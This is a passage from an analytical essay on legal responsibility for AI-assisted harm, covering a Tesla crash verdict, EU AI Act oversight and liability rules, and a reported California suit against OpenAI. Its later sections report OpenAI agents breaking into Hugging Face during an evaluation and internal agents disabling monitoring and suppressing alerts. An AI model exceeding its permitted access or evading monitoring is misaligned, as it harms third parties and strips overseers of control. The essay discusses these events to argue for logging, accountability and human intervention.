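McGee could easily have prevented the crash by looking up. Nobody at Tesla could have watched the road for him, and a driver usually knows better than anyone whether he is paying attention. Drivers who could pass all the blame to the manufacturer would also have less reason to pay attention. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla's appeal, stresses in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

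These are good reasons to give the driver a large share of the blame, but they don't show that the maker should have none. Suppose 500,000 people use a driver-assistance system and each looks away at a dangerous moment once in ten years. No driver plans to do this, but the maker can expect about 50,000 such lapses a year. An alert that brought back the driver's attention in even one case in ten would cut short 5,000 of them a year. So although each driver is best placed to prevent their own lapse, the maker is best placed to reduce the total.

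Blaming the user is harder to justify when somebody else sets the pace of work. An employee whose employer requires them to approve 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, however conscientious they are, and the employer should answer for that quota.

### What the EU's AI Act requires beforehand

The Florida jury assigned responsibility six years after the crash. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead sets duties that organisations must meet before anything goes wrong. Together, four of its articles address literacy, accessibility and accountability.

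The Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use one in their work. Most of the Act's demanding rules apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months. The main reason was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

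| Article | Main duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Support AI literacy among staff | Providers and deployers of any AI system | February 2025; reworded in July 2026, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| 14 | Make high-risk systems that people can oversee | Providers | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 16 | Meet accessibility rules, among other duties | Providers of high-risk systems | As for Article 14 |
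| 26 | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs | Deployers of high-risk systems | As for Article 14 |

High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Organisations have until August 2030 to make systems intended for public authorities comply.

### Literacy and awareness of automation bias

Article 4 originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to "support the development" of it, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The EU said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms. The new text gives the Commission and member states extra tasks but also keeps a duty on employers. *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*,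 a summary by the law firm Cooley, however, describes the duty as shifting to the Commission and member states.

A single lecture might satisfy the weaker rule. Even the original rule might not have achieved much, since the doctors in Lahore had 20 hours of training and still did much worse when the AI's advice contained errors.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier question whether awareness is the right target and whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects how a system's design and the setting where it is used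 can cause the bias.

Their criticism seems right. A regulator can easily check that a screen displays a warning about automation bias, but that check reveals little about whether anyone still looks carefully after the 300th case. A stronger rule could require providers to plant errors under realistic working conditions and report how many of them typical overseers catch.

When AI identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check adds little if both people defer to the same confidence score. The law allows exceptions in policing and border control, where a false match can do particular harm.

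### Accessibility and the duties of organisations that use AI

Article 16 requires providers of high-risk systems to follow the EU's accessibility directives, which cover websites, apps and a range of consumer products. The law firm Hogan Lovells says in *EU AI Act* that this requirement has received far less attention than topics such as risk classification.

The accessibility duty addresses only half of the problem that blind users face, because a system that works with a screen reader may still give them no way to check its answers. It also applies only to high-risk systems, which probably excludes most apps that describe photographs. Where it does apply, it could make a difference. For example, a recruitment agency might employ a blind person to oversee a system that ranks job applicants. If the system showed the reasons for its rankings only as a coloured chart, that person could not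 do the job.

*Article 26* of the Commission's text comes closest to addressing the moral crumple zone. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a serious risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system in their workplace.

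But the article leaves organisations free to decide how to arrange oversight, and sets no minimum time per decision. The employee with 72 seconds for each case might have formal authority but no chance to use it. *Better together*, a legal paper on oversight in the Act, notes that one purpose of assigning oversight to people is to provide accountability where AI systems have no legal liability. Making people accountable without giving them real control begins to create a moral crumple zone. The paper concludes that the Act only partly puts such aims into practice.

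### What the Act leaves out

Few of the partnerships described so far come under the high-risk rules. AI for reading mammograms probably does, as a medical device, although the Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection. Ordinary coding agents are not high-risk. The Act exempts purely military systems, so it would not cover a fighter jet's collision-avoidance system.

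The oversight rules would not have applied directly to McGee's car either, because the Act leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle-safety law and a private driver is not a deployer. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, according to Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the amended text. It does cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning tests of a system's intended purpose outside a laboratory. It is unclear whether that would include agents that escape from a laboratory test.

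### Product liability from December 2026

The AI Act mainly sets duties and penalties, while the revised Product Liability Directive gives injured people a way to get compensation. The directive applies to products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. This makes Matthias's responsibility gap less important for compensation, because a maker can be liable for a defect without being at fault for it.

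A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how the company presented it, how people could be expected to use it, and how any ability to keep learning affects it. A name such as "Autopilot" could therefore count as evidence. The maker can also be liable for a defect it later introduces through an update. If the technology is so complex that the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect, the court can presume that the product was defective, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

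Unlike the Florida court, the directive does not reduce a maker's liability to the victim when somebody else's negligence contributed to the injury along with the defective product. On the Florida jury's figures, a maker found liable under this rule would owe the full $129 million in compensation instead of $43 million, and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. If the driver could not pay, the maker would bear the loss, not the victims. But the directive provides no punitive damages, so even a reckless maker would owe far less than the $243 million total in Florida.

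### When hundreds of agents act together

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, as METR reported in August. These agents had no driver or approving employee who could have prevented the harm.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) says the complaint describes about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. California alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets. The court has not yet ruled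 on the allegations.

The state relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It wants court orders forcing OpenAI to change its conduct, penalties, repayment of money obtained improperly, and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count violations another way, such as by misleading statements, but the orders and the surrender of profits are probably the greater threat to the company.

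OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that he also pointed to the company's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

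Whether there is a responsibility gap depends largely on whether anyone could have predicted what the agents did. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If that is right, there is no gap, because the company could have seen the danger and taken precautions. The number of incidents would support this claim only if enough of them happened before the attack.

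If every major lab has identified the problem, as OpenAI suggests in its reply, rules for the whole industry may be fairer than a suit against one company. But it would then be difficult to describe the problem as unforeseeable.

European law might not have helped much in a case like this. The AI Act largely exempts testing before release, and the Product Liability Directive compensates people, not companies such as Hugging Face.

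### Records, a named party and someone who can intervene

To explain a failure involving many agents, investigators first need to know which agent did what. A useful record would identify the agent, the version of its model, the instruction it was following, the information it received and the permission it used. Without such a record, investigators could know that 700 agents took part in an attack but not which one started it or whether a person had told it to.

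The agents must not be able to change the record. Boone reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. An organisation could keep the record on a separate system where the agents can add entries but not edit or delete them.

It also needs to keep the log for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, as Article 26 requires. Six months would be far too short in breast screening, where the Swedish trial needed two years of follow-up. Claims under the Product Liability Directive can generally arise up to ten years after a product goes on the market, and up to 25 years for some injuries that are slow to appear.

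Someone then has to answer for what the record shows. Article 16 requires providers to put their name and contact address on a high-risk system or its documents. When several companies contribute to one system, the provider may be less obvious. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the Act's rule for such cases. Under that rule, for example, a firm that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties.

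The original maker must then give the firm technical documents, tell it about known failures and let it test the system. The 2026 amendments spelled out this duty and added fines for breaking it. But the maker has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A firm that ignores this prohibition could end up with all the provider's responsibilities and too little information to meet them. An unfairly rejected applicant would know to complain to that firm, but the firm might be unable to explain what went wrong.

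Finally, the people assigned to oversee the agents need enough power to change what the agents do. If 700 agents each took one action a minute, a person approving every action would have to review 42,000 an hour. The overseer would instead have to set limits in advance, such as which networks the agents can reach, and be able to stop all the agents at once. An automated monitor could flag unusual cases for a person to review.

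The organisation also has to let overseers use this power. Suppose an overseer halts the agents on a mistaken suspicion and the firm loses a day's work. If the firm disciplines the overseer, whoever is on duty next time will probably wait for proof, and by then the agents may have done the damage.
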